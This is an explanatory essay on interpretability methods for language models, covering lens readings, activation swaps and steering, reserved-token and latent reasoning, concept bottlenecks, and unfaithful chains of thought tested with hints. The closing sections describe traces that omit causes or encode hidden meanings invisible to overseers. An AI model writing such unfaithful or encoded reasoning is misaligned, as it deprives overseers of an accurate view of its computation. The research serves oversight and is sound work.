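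*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) tested word swaps in prompts that asked Google's Gemma-3-4B for an antonym or a French translation. Copying in the whole activation for a new word produced the new answer in 80% of antonym prompts and 88% of translation prompts. Swapping only the Jacobian lens patterns did so in at most 1%. The activation clearly held the word, but the lens did not capture it well enough for the edit to work. This problem seems to affect words with several senses, since words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower in the lens at an early layer.

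The lens also misses concepts that no single token expresses, such as Nanda's example of twenty-two in a model that writes each digit as a separate token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that readings from early layers are noisy. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, readings are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that earlier layers might contain relevant content that the lens doesn't detect.

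In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to the comparison with consciousness, arguing that these patterns are an unfalsifiable way to track it. Experiments can still settle the separate question of whether swapping "spider" for "ant" changes a model's answer.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Zahedi and colleagues also studied a task in which the same unwritten word could be read in two places. Gemma had to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer is Austin, and a model that works it out in two steps has to find Texas first. Gemma correctly answered 25 of 46 prompts about US cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere, where the intermediate step is a country. The researchers analysed only the prompts it answered correctly.

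At the city token, the Jacobian lens ranked the right state among its top five words from about layer 7 of 34, while the logit lens did so only from about layer 22. At the last token, the state was also readable from about layer 23, and the capital appeared about four layers later.

To find out whether the model used the state, they edited the activation h with this formula:

h′ = h − (h·d_old) d_old + s |h·d_old| d_new

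Here d_old and d_new are the lens directions for the old and new states, each of length 1, and s is the strength of the edit. Suppose the activation has a component of 3 along the Texas direction and s is 4, as in this experiment. The edit subtracts 3 along the Texas direction, adds 12 along the California direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model computes the capital from this activation, it should now answer Sacramento.

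At the city token, the swap made the model output the new state's capital in 92% of 40 US pairs and the new country's capital in 98% of the world pairs. Random edits never succeeded. At the last token, the swap worked in at most 8% of US pairs and 22% of world pairs, even though the state could be decoded with the lens there too. On the Dallas question, the last-token swap made the model output "California".

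Zahedi and colleagues then copied whole activations from the same question about Oakland. Up to layer 24, copying the activation at the city token changed the answer, while copying the one at the last token had no effect. From layer 25, this was reversed, because the relevant information from the city token had already been transferred to the last token.

They conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city token and does not use the copy at the last token. There is good evidence that "Texas" at the city token matters, but the conclusion about the last token is less certain, because the swap may be the wrong kind of edit there. Near the end of the network, a word's lens direction mainly makes the model output that word, which would explain the answer "California". The whole activation at the last token did affect the answer, so the model was using something in it,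 perhaps an early form of "Austin".

In 77% of the world-city questions, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country, as it would if the model had memorised which capital goes with each city. Yet swapping the country redirected the answer in 98% of pairs. The swap shows that the model can get from a country to its capital, but not that it normally answers these questions that way.

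### If the model had written "Texas"

Suppose the model had first written "Dallas is in Texas." An experimenter could replace "Texas" with "California", let the model continue and see whether it writes "Sacramento". The experimenter needs no lens or access to the activations, and doesn't have to choose a layer, direction or strength.

As with the edited carry, an unchanged answer would have been hard to interpret, because Gemma already has "Texas" in its activations at the word "Dallas", and editing the written "Texas" would not change that copy.

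The text also would not have shown that the state was readable in two places and affected the answer very differently in each. It would not have suggested that the model might use a memorised shortcut for world cities, because a model can write "Australia" on the way to "Canberra" whether or not it needs that step. Asking for the sentence also changes the task, because Gemma answered the original questions without writing anything in between. An edited trace can't show how it did that.

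### Changing the state behind a written letter

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests whether a model that writes out its intermediate states will recompute the next state from an edited value. The edit changes the activations behind a written letter but leaves the letter itself unchanged.

The model had to track an object with eight possible positions. One version of the task has the same structure as turning and flipping a square card. A quarter turn followed by a flip leaves the card half a turn away from where the reverse order would. Counting the moves is therefore not enough to find the position, because one bit of it depends on their order. Shih and colleagues call this the hidden bit, although the model writes it in the trace as the letter P or R. The other version has different rules for updating this bit.

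They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write the position after every move. For the test, they gave it a correct trace up to some position s. They then altered the activation z at the letter for the hidden bit, at layer 12 of 28:

z̃ = z + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here s̃ is position s with its hidden bit reversed, and μ is the average activation for a position. Π keeps only 16 directions that separate the two values of the bit. After the edit, the text might still show P while this part of the activation corresponds to R. If the model computes from the activation, it should apply the next move to s̃ instead of s. Shih and colleagues scored only cases where using s̃ would change the next hidden bit.

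The next bit followed the edited position in 91% of cases in the card version and 80% in the other. Edits of the same dimension in random directions did so in about 2%. In a second model, Mistral-7B, the next bit followed the edited position in 94% of cases in the card version and 93% in the other.

An edit of this kind could work by inserting a fixed answer. Shih and colleagues used two controls to rule this out:

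- **A different next move.** They kept the edited position and changed the move that followed. The model's prediction changed to suit the new move. The bit that was right for the actual move was 68 percentage points more common than the bit for the alternative move in the card version, and 57 points more common in the other.
- **A conflicting continuation.** They copied in an activation from a real trace where the same position had led to a different next bit. The model followed the current move in 90% of cases in the card version and 80% in the other. In the remaining cases it followed the continuation from the other trace.

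These results are strong evidence that the model treated the edited value as a position and updated it. The effect persisted when the model wrote its own trace. Among traces that were correct up to the edit, the final answer followed the edited position in 85% of cases in the card version and 72% in the other version. In the other version, however, the next bit followed it in only 66% of cases, below the 70% success threshold Shih and colleagues had set in advance.

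The same edit worked no better than chance in the original Qwen model and in one trained only on final answers. A probe could still read the written bit perfectly in both, because the bit was a letter in the text. In the second version of the task, both models' activations showed little sign of the next bit, so the models probably hadn't learned to update the position. Training on traces taught the model to use the letter in its computation.

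### Edits the model would never produce itself

Shih and colleagues contrast this edit with steering, which adds a direction to an activation to push the model towards some behaviour. They tested steering vectors built by averaging activations from prompts with worked examples. One was meant to make a Llama model translate English into Spanish, and another to make Qwen put verbs into the past tense. They scrambled the examples in the test prompts so that the right task was no longer clear.

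Both steering vectors changed the answer, but they did not recreate the state the model normally reaches. The Llama vector was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for a scrambled prompt and a correct one, and the Qwen vector was 77 times as long. The vectors achieved 82% (Llama) and 54% (Qwen) of the effect of patching in activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. When the researchers shrank the vectors to the length of the typical difference, these figures fell to about 2% and 1%.

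Patching the correct activation at only the chosen layer also had almost no effect, but patching it there and at all later layers produced the right answer on all 64 prompts for each model. A researcher who tried only the single layer might have concluded that the activations at the last token did not matter.

Text edits can be unnatural too. An experimenter might put a carry of 4 beside a product of 21, or insert a sentence the model would never write. But a reader can see the contradiction and try a more plausible edit, whereas someone who changes an activation has to measure how far it has moved from its usual range.

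### Words and statements

A list of words leaves out how the words relate. Chalmers argues that overseers need to know a system's propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes such as belief or desire towards a complete statement. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete statement could be a goal, a belief or an assumption made for the sake of argument. Chalmers wants a "thought log" that records the most relevant attitudes over time.

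The Jacobian lens mostly gives single words, so "Texas" could stand for the state that contains Dallas or for a state the model has just ruled out. Some probes read statements, and Chalmers describes one that combines a name and a country into "Greg lives in Italy", but it works only for the kinds of statement its designers prepared it to find.

Chains of thought already consist of sentences, so Chalmers calls them "pre-interpreted". They may also state goals and probabilities. A named step such as sport_for("scored a touchdown") gives a reader both the result and the question it answers. Chalmers writes that, in the best case, a chain of thought could serve as a sort of thought log.

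Chalmers says that chains of thought are often unfaithful, probably leave out important attitudes, and cover only systems that reason through them. If a system answers without a chain of thought, a chain it is asked to write afterwards plays no role in that answer, and there is even less reason to expect the chain to reflect how the system works. For example, if Gemma were asked to explain its answers about Dallas, it might mention Texas, but it had already given those answers without the written explanation.

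### How the methods compare

| Method | Access needed | What it reads | What it changes | Risk of unnatural inputs | Characteristic false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text edit | The trace, and a way to continue from an altered version | Written symbols, at their stated meaning | A token, and all activations from there on | Moderate, if the new text contradicts the rest | The answer stayed the same, so the model doesn't use this information |
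| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | One chosen fact | Nothing | None | The fact is decodable, so the model uses it |
| Logit or Jacobian lens | Activations and the network's weights | Words linked to an activation | Nothing | None | The word is absent, so the concept is absent |
| Activation patching | The ability to replace activations, and a second prompt | The effect on the output | One or more whole activations | Low for the activation itself, higher for its combination with the rest | This location had no effect, so the information is unimportant |
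| Swapping or steering | The ability to change activations, and a suitable direction | The effect on the output | Part of an activation | High if the edit is large | The answer changed, so the edit recreated the model's normal state |

### Using one method to check the other

Activations can help explain why a text edit failed. If a researcher changes a written "Texas" to "California" and the model still answers "Austin", they could repeat the edit and also patch the activation at "Dallas" with one from a prompt about Oakland. If the answer changes only when both are altered, the model had a second copy of the state. If patching "Dallas" alone changes the answer and the written word never makes a difference, the model was probably ignoring the word.

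A lens can also show whether an answer was present before the model wrote any reasoning. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma 400 questions with the instruction to think step by step, and examined the 258 it got right. They looked for cases where a lens ranked the final answer first somewhere in the prompt:

| Type of question | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 89% | 92% |
| Two facts | 39% | 43% |
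| Deduction and tracking objects | 53% | 63% |
| Arranging objects from clues | 7% | 5% |

A plausible wrong answer ranked first at most 5% of the time on the first three types, but 16% to 20% of the time on the last. So the lenses showed no sign of the answer to the ordering puzzles before the written steps. For the other types, the trace may often describe a conclusion the model had already reached. The researchers didn't edit these early answers, so they can't tell whether the model used them. They suggest swapping the early answer to see whether the written reasoning changes or only the final answer.

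Researchers can also use text to judge activation edits. A prompt that names a different country or city shows what the model does when it reads that word, and Zahedi and colleagues used activations from such prompts as a practical upper limit for their swaps. Without that comparison, the failed swaps on antonyms would have looked like evidence that the model did not use the word. A trace with a known update rule is even more helpful, because researchers can use it to label data for a probe and to predict the result of each edit, as Shih and colleagues did.

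Their experiment also made the two records conflict, with one value in the written text and another in the activation behind it. The model usually followed the activation, so a person reading the trace would usually have been wrong about which position the model was working from. The researchers created this mismatch themselves, so it doesn't show how often one arises in ordinary use. Measuring that would require comparing what models write with what they compute when nobody has edited either.

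## Do the symbols need names, and do they need to be written out?

A step such as carry_out=1 is discrete, has a name, and appears in the text. Researchers have built systems that lack one or more of these properties. Some models write tokens that nobody has defined, and others keep named values inside the network. Comparing these systems helps show what each property is good for.

### Sixty-four tokens without definitions

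In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) replaced written reasoning with a short sequence of reserved tokens, a method they call Abstract Chain-of-Thought. They added 64 tokens with no assigned meanings to a model's vocabulary, labelled A to Z, then AA, AB and so on. Before answering, the model writes up to 128 of these tokens, and software blocks all other tokens until the sequence is finished.

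Each new token starts with a random embedding, the vector that represents it at the network's first layer, so the model has to learn a use for it. Training has three stages:

1. The model gets a question, a written chain of thought, a run of reserved tokens and the correct answer. The reserved tokens can draw on the question and the written reasoning, but the answer can draw only on the question and the reserved tokens. Anything the answer takes from the reasoning has to pass through them.
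2. The researchers remove the written reasoning. The model generates reserved tokens from the question alone, and then trains on those tokens and the correct answer.
3. After three rounds of the first two stages, reinforcement learning makes the runs of tokens that led to good responses more likely. Another language model scores each response from 0 to 10.

In the first round, software picks the reserved tokens at random, so the choice of tokens can't carry any information about the problem. Any information from the written reasoning that affects the answer must pass through the activations at those positions, which a reader of the trace can't see. From the second round on, the model chooses the tokens.

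The table compares this method with ordinary written reasoning for Qwen3-8B, after both had gone through reinforcement learning. Token counts include the response.

| Test | Score, written reasoning | Tokens | Score, reserved tokens | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 58.4 | 496 | 60.8 | 225 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
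| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

On MATH-500 the model used 11.6 times fewer tokens and lost about two points. On AIME, the hardest test, at most 128 of the 3,438 tokens can be reserved ones, so the model wrote at least 3,300 tokens of ordinary text in its response, where it was free to keep reasoning. The reserved tokens evidently did not replace written reasoning on that test.

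It is also unclear how much the reserved tokens add. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 88.0% on MATH-500 with the tokens, and a version trained to answer directly scored 85.8%. Ramji and colleagues did not report a score for the direct version after the same reinforcement learning.

### What do the reserved tokens mean?

One question in the paper asks how many five-digit numbers are divisible by 5 and have digits that add up to 20. Both kinds of model gave the correct answer, 1,116. In the written reasoning, 597 of these numbers end in 0 and 519 end in 5, and a reader can check each count. The abstract trace begins with R, C, M, BA and Q.

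Several tests by Ramji and colleagues bear on whether these tokens work like a language. When they shuffled the tokens in finished traces, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, close to the 82.4% the model scored before any of this training. Shuffling the steps of a written chain of thought lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 81.6%. When they cut the trace to 32 tokens, accuracy fell to 84.6% with reserved tokens and 80.8% with words. The order and number of the reserved tokens therefore seem to matter, although some of the loss may come from the model being given an unfamiliar kind of trace.

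Scores also generally improved as the researchers enlarged the reserved vocabulary from one token to 64, but levelled off or fell beyond that. With only one reserved token, all traces of a given length are identical, so the improvement suggests that the model makes some use of the choice between tokens, and not just of the extra forward passes.

After reinforcement learning, the model used the token F far more than any other. The frequencies of the other tokens fell off roughly as word frequencies do in human languages. Ramji and colleagues think the model may be reusing some tokens for common concepts and keeping others for rare ones. But a token that only filled space would be common too, so frequency is weak evidence of meaning. The researchers leave it to future work to find out what concepts the tokens stand for.

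They also suggest that the tokens could give people a new way to monitor a model. At present, an overseer could count the tokens, delete them or swap one for another, but could not predict what the swap should do. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule for readable symbols, the whole run of tokens would count as one opaque stretch of up to 128 passes.

### Shorter traces that people can still read

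A developer can also shorten a trace by turning common phrases into single tokens. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring token sequences in the reasoning of three models, such as "Wait, hold on" and "Let's check". They added the 250 most frequent to each model's vocabulary as "supertokens". They initialised each supertoken's embedding as the average of its parts' embeddings, then fine-tuned the model to use it. A program can turn every supertoken back into the words it replaced.

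Across five mathematics tests, traces became 8.1% shorter on average. Models given the same fine-tuning without supertokens wrote traces of almost the same length as before, so the reduction came from the new vocabulary.

Zhao and colleagues tested 15 combinations of model and test to see whether accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original. It did in three combinations. The data were inconclusive in 11, often because the test had only 30 questions. In the remaining one, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 3.3 points on MATH-500.

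The saving is small because supertokens mostly replace predictable phrases. Once a model has written "Let me", the rest of "Let me reconsider" adds little information. The numbers and equations in each problem still take nearly as many tokens as before. Reserved tokens save much more because the model no longer writes most of those values.

Supertokens also make it easier to count the moves in a trace. A phrase that refers back to the problem was three times as likely to come just before a change of strategy in correct traces as in incorrect ones, while in incorrect traces it was about twice as likely to come before an expression of doubt. Zhao and colleagues present these as correlations, which don't show that the phrases helped the model reach its answer. They also point out that an ordinary text search could find similar patterns.

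### Finding the steps in unwritten reasoning

Some models pass intermediate results from one step to the next without choosing tokens. In two such methods, Coconut and CODI, the model feeds its top layer's vector back in as the next input. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, asked whether people could recover the steps from these vectors. They trained two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, with each method and let them use six vectors per problem.

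Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed the vectors. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any vectors, while models that wrote their reasoning in words needed 47% to 98% of their steps. This casts doubt on earlier researchers' claim that Coconut used its vectors on these puzzles to search many paths at once. On school mathematics problems, all the models needed at least some of their vectors, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for the steps there.

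They converted each vector into a list of the ten vocabulary tokens it was closest to, much as the logit lens does. A program then searched these lists for a known correct solution, working backwards from the answer and requiring each number to appear before any result that depended on it. One problem was to find the total time for three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top-ranked numbers for Coconut's vectors were 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two products and their sum.

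The program found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, counting any number that appears in the question as found. Without that allowance, the rate was 65% for GPT-2 Small with Coconut and 8% to 17% for the other three models, whose vectors mostly contained results rather than the numbers used to calculate them. The lists rarely showed whether the model had added or multiplied. Solutions taken from other problems turned up at most 8% of the time, so the matches were not just chance.

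To search without a known solution, Dilgren and Wiegreffe proposed possible steps and tested them by changing a number in the question. If a vector really held 3 × 10, then changing the 3 to a 4 should change its top-ranked number from 30 to 40. For GPT-2 Small with Coconut, they recovered a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three such tests per step had to succeed, and for 67% when all three had to. Recovery was much less common for wrong answers. The tests show that the vectors follow the numbers in the question, but not that the answer depends on the vectors, because changing the question also changes the network's other activations.

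These results suggest that people can sometimes name a model's intermediate results after training, but the conditions were favourable. Both methods train the model on written solutions before or while it learns to use vectors, and the researchers knew they were looking for whole numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the approach may fail on models with a weaker connection to written language.

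### Asking a model to define a new word

Names can also come from the model itself. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about 2025 research by John Hewitt and colleagues, describes how to teach a model a new word for a pattern in a set of examples. The researchers freeze the model and train only the new word's embedding. In one experiment, the examples were very short answers, and every prompt ended by asking for a "~concept answer".

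The researchers then asked the model, Gemma-3-4B, for synonyms of ~concept. One was "lack", which they at first took for a failure. But when they requested a tiramisu recipe as "a lack answer", the model listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers in one-word sentences and finished with "Repeat." Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce an answer this terse. The word even worked to some extent on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

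Hewitt and colleagues call this test plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word with its proposed definition and check whether the model behaves the same way. "Lack" passes, but a person who saw it in a trace would not guess that it meant "brief". The test therefore shows how a definition affects the model, but not whether people would understand it.

Longer definitions can be clearer. After the researchers trained a new word on incorrect answers, the model described such answers as showing a complete lack of understanding of the prompt. According to the post, nobody yet knows when models can describe a pattern this way. A similar test might help with reserved tokens. If someone thought R meant "split into cases", they could replace R with those words and see whether the model carried on as before.

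### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck keeps the names but doesn't write anything out. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, summarise it as

x → c → y

The first part of the network turns an input x into a list of numbers c, one for each concept that people have named in advance. The second part predicts the answer y from those numbers alone. The training data has to include labels for the concepts as well as the answers.

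In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added such a layer to existing language models. For restaurant and shop reviews, they used ChatGPT to list 248 concepts that might appear in positive or negative reviews, such as "overpriced". Another model scored how well each review matched each concept, and the units of the new layer learned to reproduce these scores. A final layer multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and adds up the results.

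Here is how that might work for a review that praises the food but complains about the price. The numbers are invented.

| Concept | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazing flavours | 0.6 | +2 | +1.2 |
| Generous portions | 0.3 | +1 | +0.3 |
| Overpriced | 0.8 | −3 | −2.4 |

The total is −0.9, so the model classifies the review as negative. Overriding a unit means replacing its activation with another number. Setting "overpriced" to 0 raises the total to +1.5, which changes the classification to positive. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate this effect beforehand, unlike the effect of a text edit.

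When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" unit, their model changed its classification of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews (79%) complained about high prices. On four classification tests, their models scored within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuned ones.

Generating text is harder, because no short list of concepts contains everything a model needs to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore placed unnamed units beside the named ones. The model could then encode a concept in the unnamed units and make little use of the named one. To prevent this, they trained a classifier to detect the concept in the unnamed units, while training those units to make the classifier fail.

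They tested the result by setting one named unit to a high value and checking whether the model wrote text in the matching category. With 14 categories to choose from, this worked 76% of the time, compared with 21% for a version trained without the classifier. In both versions, the named units identified the category of a given text with about 99% accuracy, so in the version without the classifier they labelled text accurately but had little control over what the model wrote.

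### Steerling and its 33,732 concepts

Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs with about eight billion parameters, extends the design to general text with 33,732 named concepts. To create the concepts, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped about 14 million distinct tags by similarity, and had the model name the groups. About 38% of the concepts concern science and 8% medicine.

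The researchers also asked eight people to rate the names. The raters saw the words most typical of passages labelled with a concept and scored several possible names for it from 1 to 5. The library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and the names of other, similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less. The ratings covered only 34 concepts. They show that the names suit the labelled passages, but they don't show what the trained units respond to.

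At each position, Steerling's main network produces a vector h, which the concept layer splits into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, belongs to the named concepts. Each has its own vector Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1, and k̂ is the sum of all the kᵢKᵢ. The second part, û, comes from a much larger set of unnamed concepts. The remainder, ε, is whatever the first two leave out. The model's score for a possible next token y is then

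score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the token's list of weights. This gives the exact contribution of every concept to every token.

The sum is exact by definition because the remainder, ε, makes up any difference. It would still be exact if the named concepts contributed nothing. To address this problem, Madsen and colleagues randomly remove ε during training and train the unnamed concepts to replace it. They also measure how much of each prediction comes from concepts, but this measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a high score would not show that the named ones contribute much.

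Steerling was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues also found that adding concepts carried a small penalty that stayed constant as they scaled the models up.

The concept layer comes after all the layers of the main network, so it can show which concepts contributed to a word, but not how the network identified those concepts as relevant. Its training labels also indicate only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. If Steerling were multiplying 3773 by 20, the layer would be more likely to show a topic such as arithmetic than a carry of 1.

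Madsen and colleagues steer the model by adding a concept's vector to the activations in several layers of the main network. Subtracting the vector to remove a concept also raises the scores of words whose vectors point in the opposite direction. When they suppressed "academic and commercial publishing" this way, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now remove a concept by lowering only the scores that it would have raised.

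### Leakage

A unit can hold more information than its name describes, which is called leakage. Suppose a bottleneck has a unit named "carry". When the model computes 7 × 2 = 14, the ones digit is 4 and the carry is 1. If the unit's value is 1.04, a reader will round it to 1 and be right about the carry. But a later layer could multiply the extra 0.04 by 100 and recover the ones digit.

Suppose an experimenter overrides the unit with exactly 1. The carry is already 1, so the answer should not change, but the edit also deletes the digit stored in the unit. The later layer then gets a digit of 0 and gives a wrong answer. The experimenter might mistakenly conclude that the model has trouble with carries.

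Madsen and colleagues give the example of a unit named "sports" that also encodes gender. Someone could calculate exactly how the unit affects the output and still be misled about the reason.

Leakage can come from the labels too. Sun and colleagues obtained separate lists of concepts for positive and negative reviews, and set a concept's score to zero whenever the review belonged to the other category. If "overpriced" came from the negative list, a positive review that complains about the price would score zero for it. The unit therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". On the review data, this correction raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%, but it also gave the units information about the answer that isn't reflected in their names. This may help explain why, when the researchers switched off "overpriced", a fifth of the reviews whose predictions changed did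 not seem to complain about prices.

Madsen and colleagues try to limit leakage by replacing Steerling's own activations with the correct labels during training. They always do this at the start and do it less often later. The labels are either 0 or 1, so they can't carry extra information in small differences such as 0.04. After training, the model uses its own activations, which can again take any value between 0 and 1.

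### Can doctors correct a model by changing its concepts?

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing a model's internal values could correct medical errors. The test used 400 short cases, 144 of which described a hazard such as a drug interaction or an emergency in pregnancy. A physician wrote 200, and the rest were real messages from patients. The models replied in free text, and a program searched the replies for words that showed the model had recognised a hazard. Steerling detected 51 of the 144 hazards, and Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, detected 65.

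The researchers then tried to make the models catch the hazards they had missed without losing the ones they had found:

- In Steerling, they overrode the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard, or randomly chosen concepts for comparison.
- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as combinations of many simpler features. They then fixed the 20 features most associated with hazards at the levels typical of detected cases.
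- Also in Qwen, they pushed activations in the direction that separates detected hazards from missed ones. They did this at layer 22, which they had chosen with the logit lens, and at layer 23, which they had chosen with a probe.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
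| Qwen, hazard features fixed | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling figures cover only the cases written by the physician. Raising the hazard concepts instead of setting them to 0 produced no net gain either. In Qwen, the strongest push at layer 23 gave the best result, a net gain of 15 cases, but left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers worked out the direction of the push from the same cases they tested it on, so it may do worse on new ones.

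Basu and colleagues conclude that current methods can find out what a model represents but can't reliably use this to correct it. Their experiment on Steerling is weaker evidence for this than it appears. They report that 99.92% of its concept activations were below 0.01, so a randomly chosen concept was almost certainly close to 0 already, and setting it to 0 would barely change it. Even so, 55 of 132 answers changed. The model generated its baseline responses partly at random, so many answers might have changed on a second run without any override. The method also differs from the steering that Madsen and colleagues describe, which changes activations in several layers.

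The claim that Qwen's activations contain much more information about hazards than its replies also needs some caution. A probe of the activations scored 0.982 on a measure of how often the probe ranks a hazardous case above a harmless one. Basu and colleagues subtract Qwen's 45% detection rate from this score and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. A better program for interpreting the replies also raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%.

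Differences in who wrote the cases may have helped the probe. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that could only distinguish the physician's writing from patients' messages would score about 0.83. The activations probably contain information about hazards, but this experiment doesn't show how much of it Qwen failed to use.

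### What each property adds

The systems differ in which of the three properties they have:

| System | Discrete | Named | Written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named steps or supertokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coconut and CODI | No | Only by decoding afterwards | No, but passed to the next step |
| Concept bottleneck | No | Yes | No |

Discreteness limits what one symbol can hold. A written carry can be 1 or 2 but not 1.04, which rules out the kind of leakage in the example above. Discreteness also lets an experimenter replace one symbol with another that the model could have written itself. Abstract Chain-of-Thought has this advantage, but the meaning of its tokens is still unknown.

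When a symbol has a name, researchers can predict what editing it should do. Zhu and colleagues could calculate the product that should follow from each carry they changed, whereas nobody can say what should happen to the answer 1,116 if R becomes C. Researchers can also test whether a name is correct. But a correctly named unit may have little effect on the output, as happened in Sun and colleagues' text generator.

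Writing a symbol out makes it available to every layer in later passes. Coconut's vectors are available in the same way, so a model doesn't need readable text to carry out a longer computation. Only writing lets the people overseeing the model read and edit the symbols without access to the network. Developers could give up this benefit without making the model less capable.

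## In what ways can the symbols misrepresent the computation?

A model can write a readable trace and reach the right answer, and a person who takes the trace at face value can still be wrong about how the model got there. Suppose a model doing long multiplication writes carry_out=1. There are four ways this could mislead a reader:

- The trace omits a cause. The user had suggested a figure for the product and the model worked towards it, but no step mentions the suggestion.
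- The model doesn't use the step. It gets the next digit from the numbers in the question and would have written the same digit without the carry.
- The symbol means something different to the model. The model adds 1 to every carry when writing it and subtracts 1 when reading it back, so this carry is really 0.
- The symbol holds extra information. It does stand for a carry of 1, but it also passes on something that its definition doesn't cover.

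Editing the carry can reveal that the model doesn't use a written step, although a model may ignore an edit for other reasons. The other three failures need different tests.

### Two lessons from the Catalan numbers

Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers to separate two mistakes that readers make. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each new number is a sum of products of the earlier ones:

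Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

Once a program has written 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, the next number is

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

A different program could use only the latest number, multiplying it by a fraction that depends on its position. Here the fraction is 18/6, and 14 × 18/6 is also 42. Both programs write the same sequence, so nobody can tell from the sequence which one ran. If the second program ran, a reader who knew only the first rule would wrongly assume that the 2 and the 5 helped to produce the 42.

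A trace can also leave out results. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that works out two numbers at a time and writes only the second of each pair. Its trace would be 1, 5, 42, and it would recompute the missing numbers whenever it needed them. They use the term "misconception of completeness" for the belief that a trace contains the whole process.

The misconception of shared meaning is the belief that the model reads the symbols as people do. This can be wrong, as the program that adds 10 to every Catalan number shows. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead of 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and works just as well as the ordinary version, but a reader who takes the numbers in its trace at face value will get every one wrong.

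An audit would catch this code, because applying the Catalan rule to the written numbers gives 11×24 + 11×15 + 12×12 + 15×11 + 24×11 = 1,002, not 52. Other codes would pass, such as one in which a program that only adds numbers writes each number doubled. It would write 2 + 3 = 5 as 4 + 6 = 10, which is also a correct sum. Words are even harder to check. Levy and colleagues point out that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something unrelated to reconsidering.

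These are invented programs. For real language models, researchers have collected the most evidence on omitted causes.

### The hint test

To detect an omission, an experimenter has to know of a cause that the trace ought to mention. The hint test creates one:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
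3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the trace mentions the hint.

The result is the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint.

Turpin and colleagues established this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased prompts with suggested answers from a supposed expert or with patterns in the positions of the correct options. The biases changed models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, but the written explanations didn't mention them. The post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* notes that the researchers compared similar cases that differed in the bias, without editing the explanations. The answers could differ even when no explanation mentioned the bias, so something other than the written reasoning must have affected the answers.

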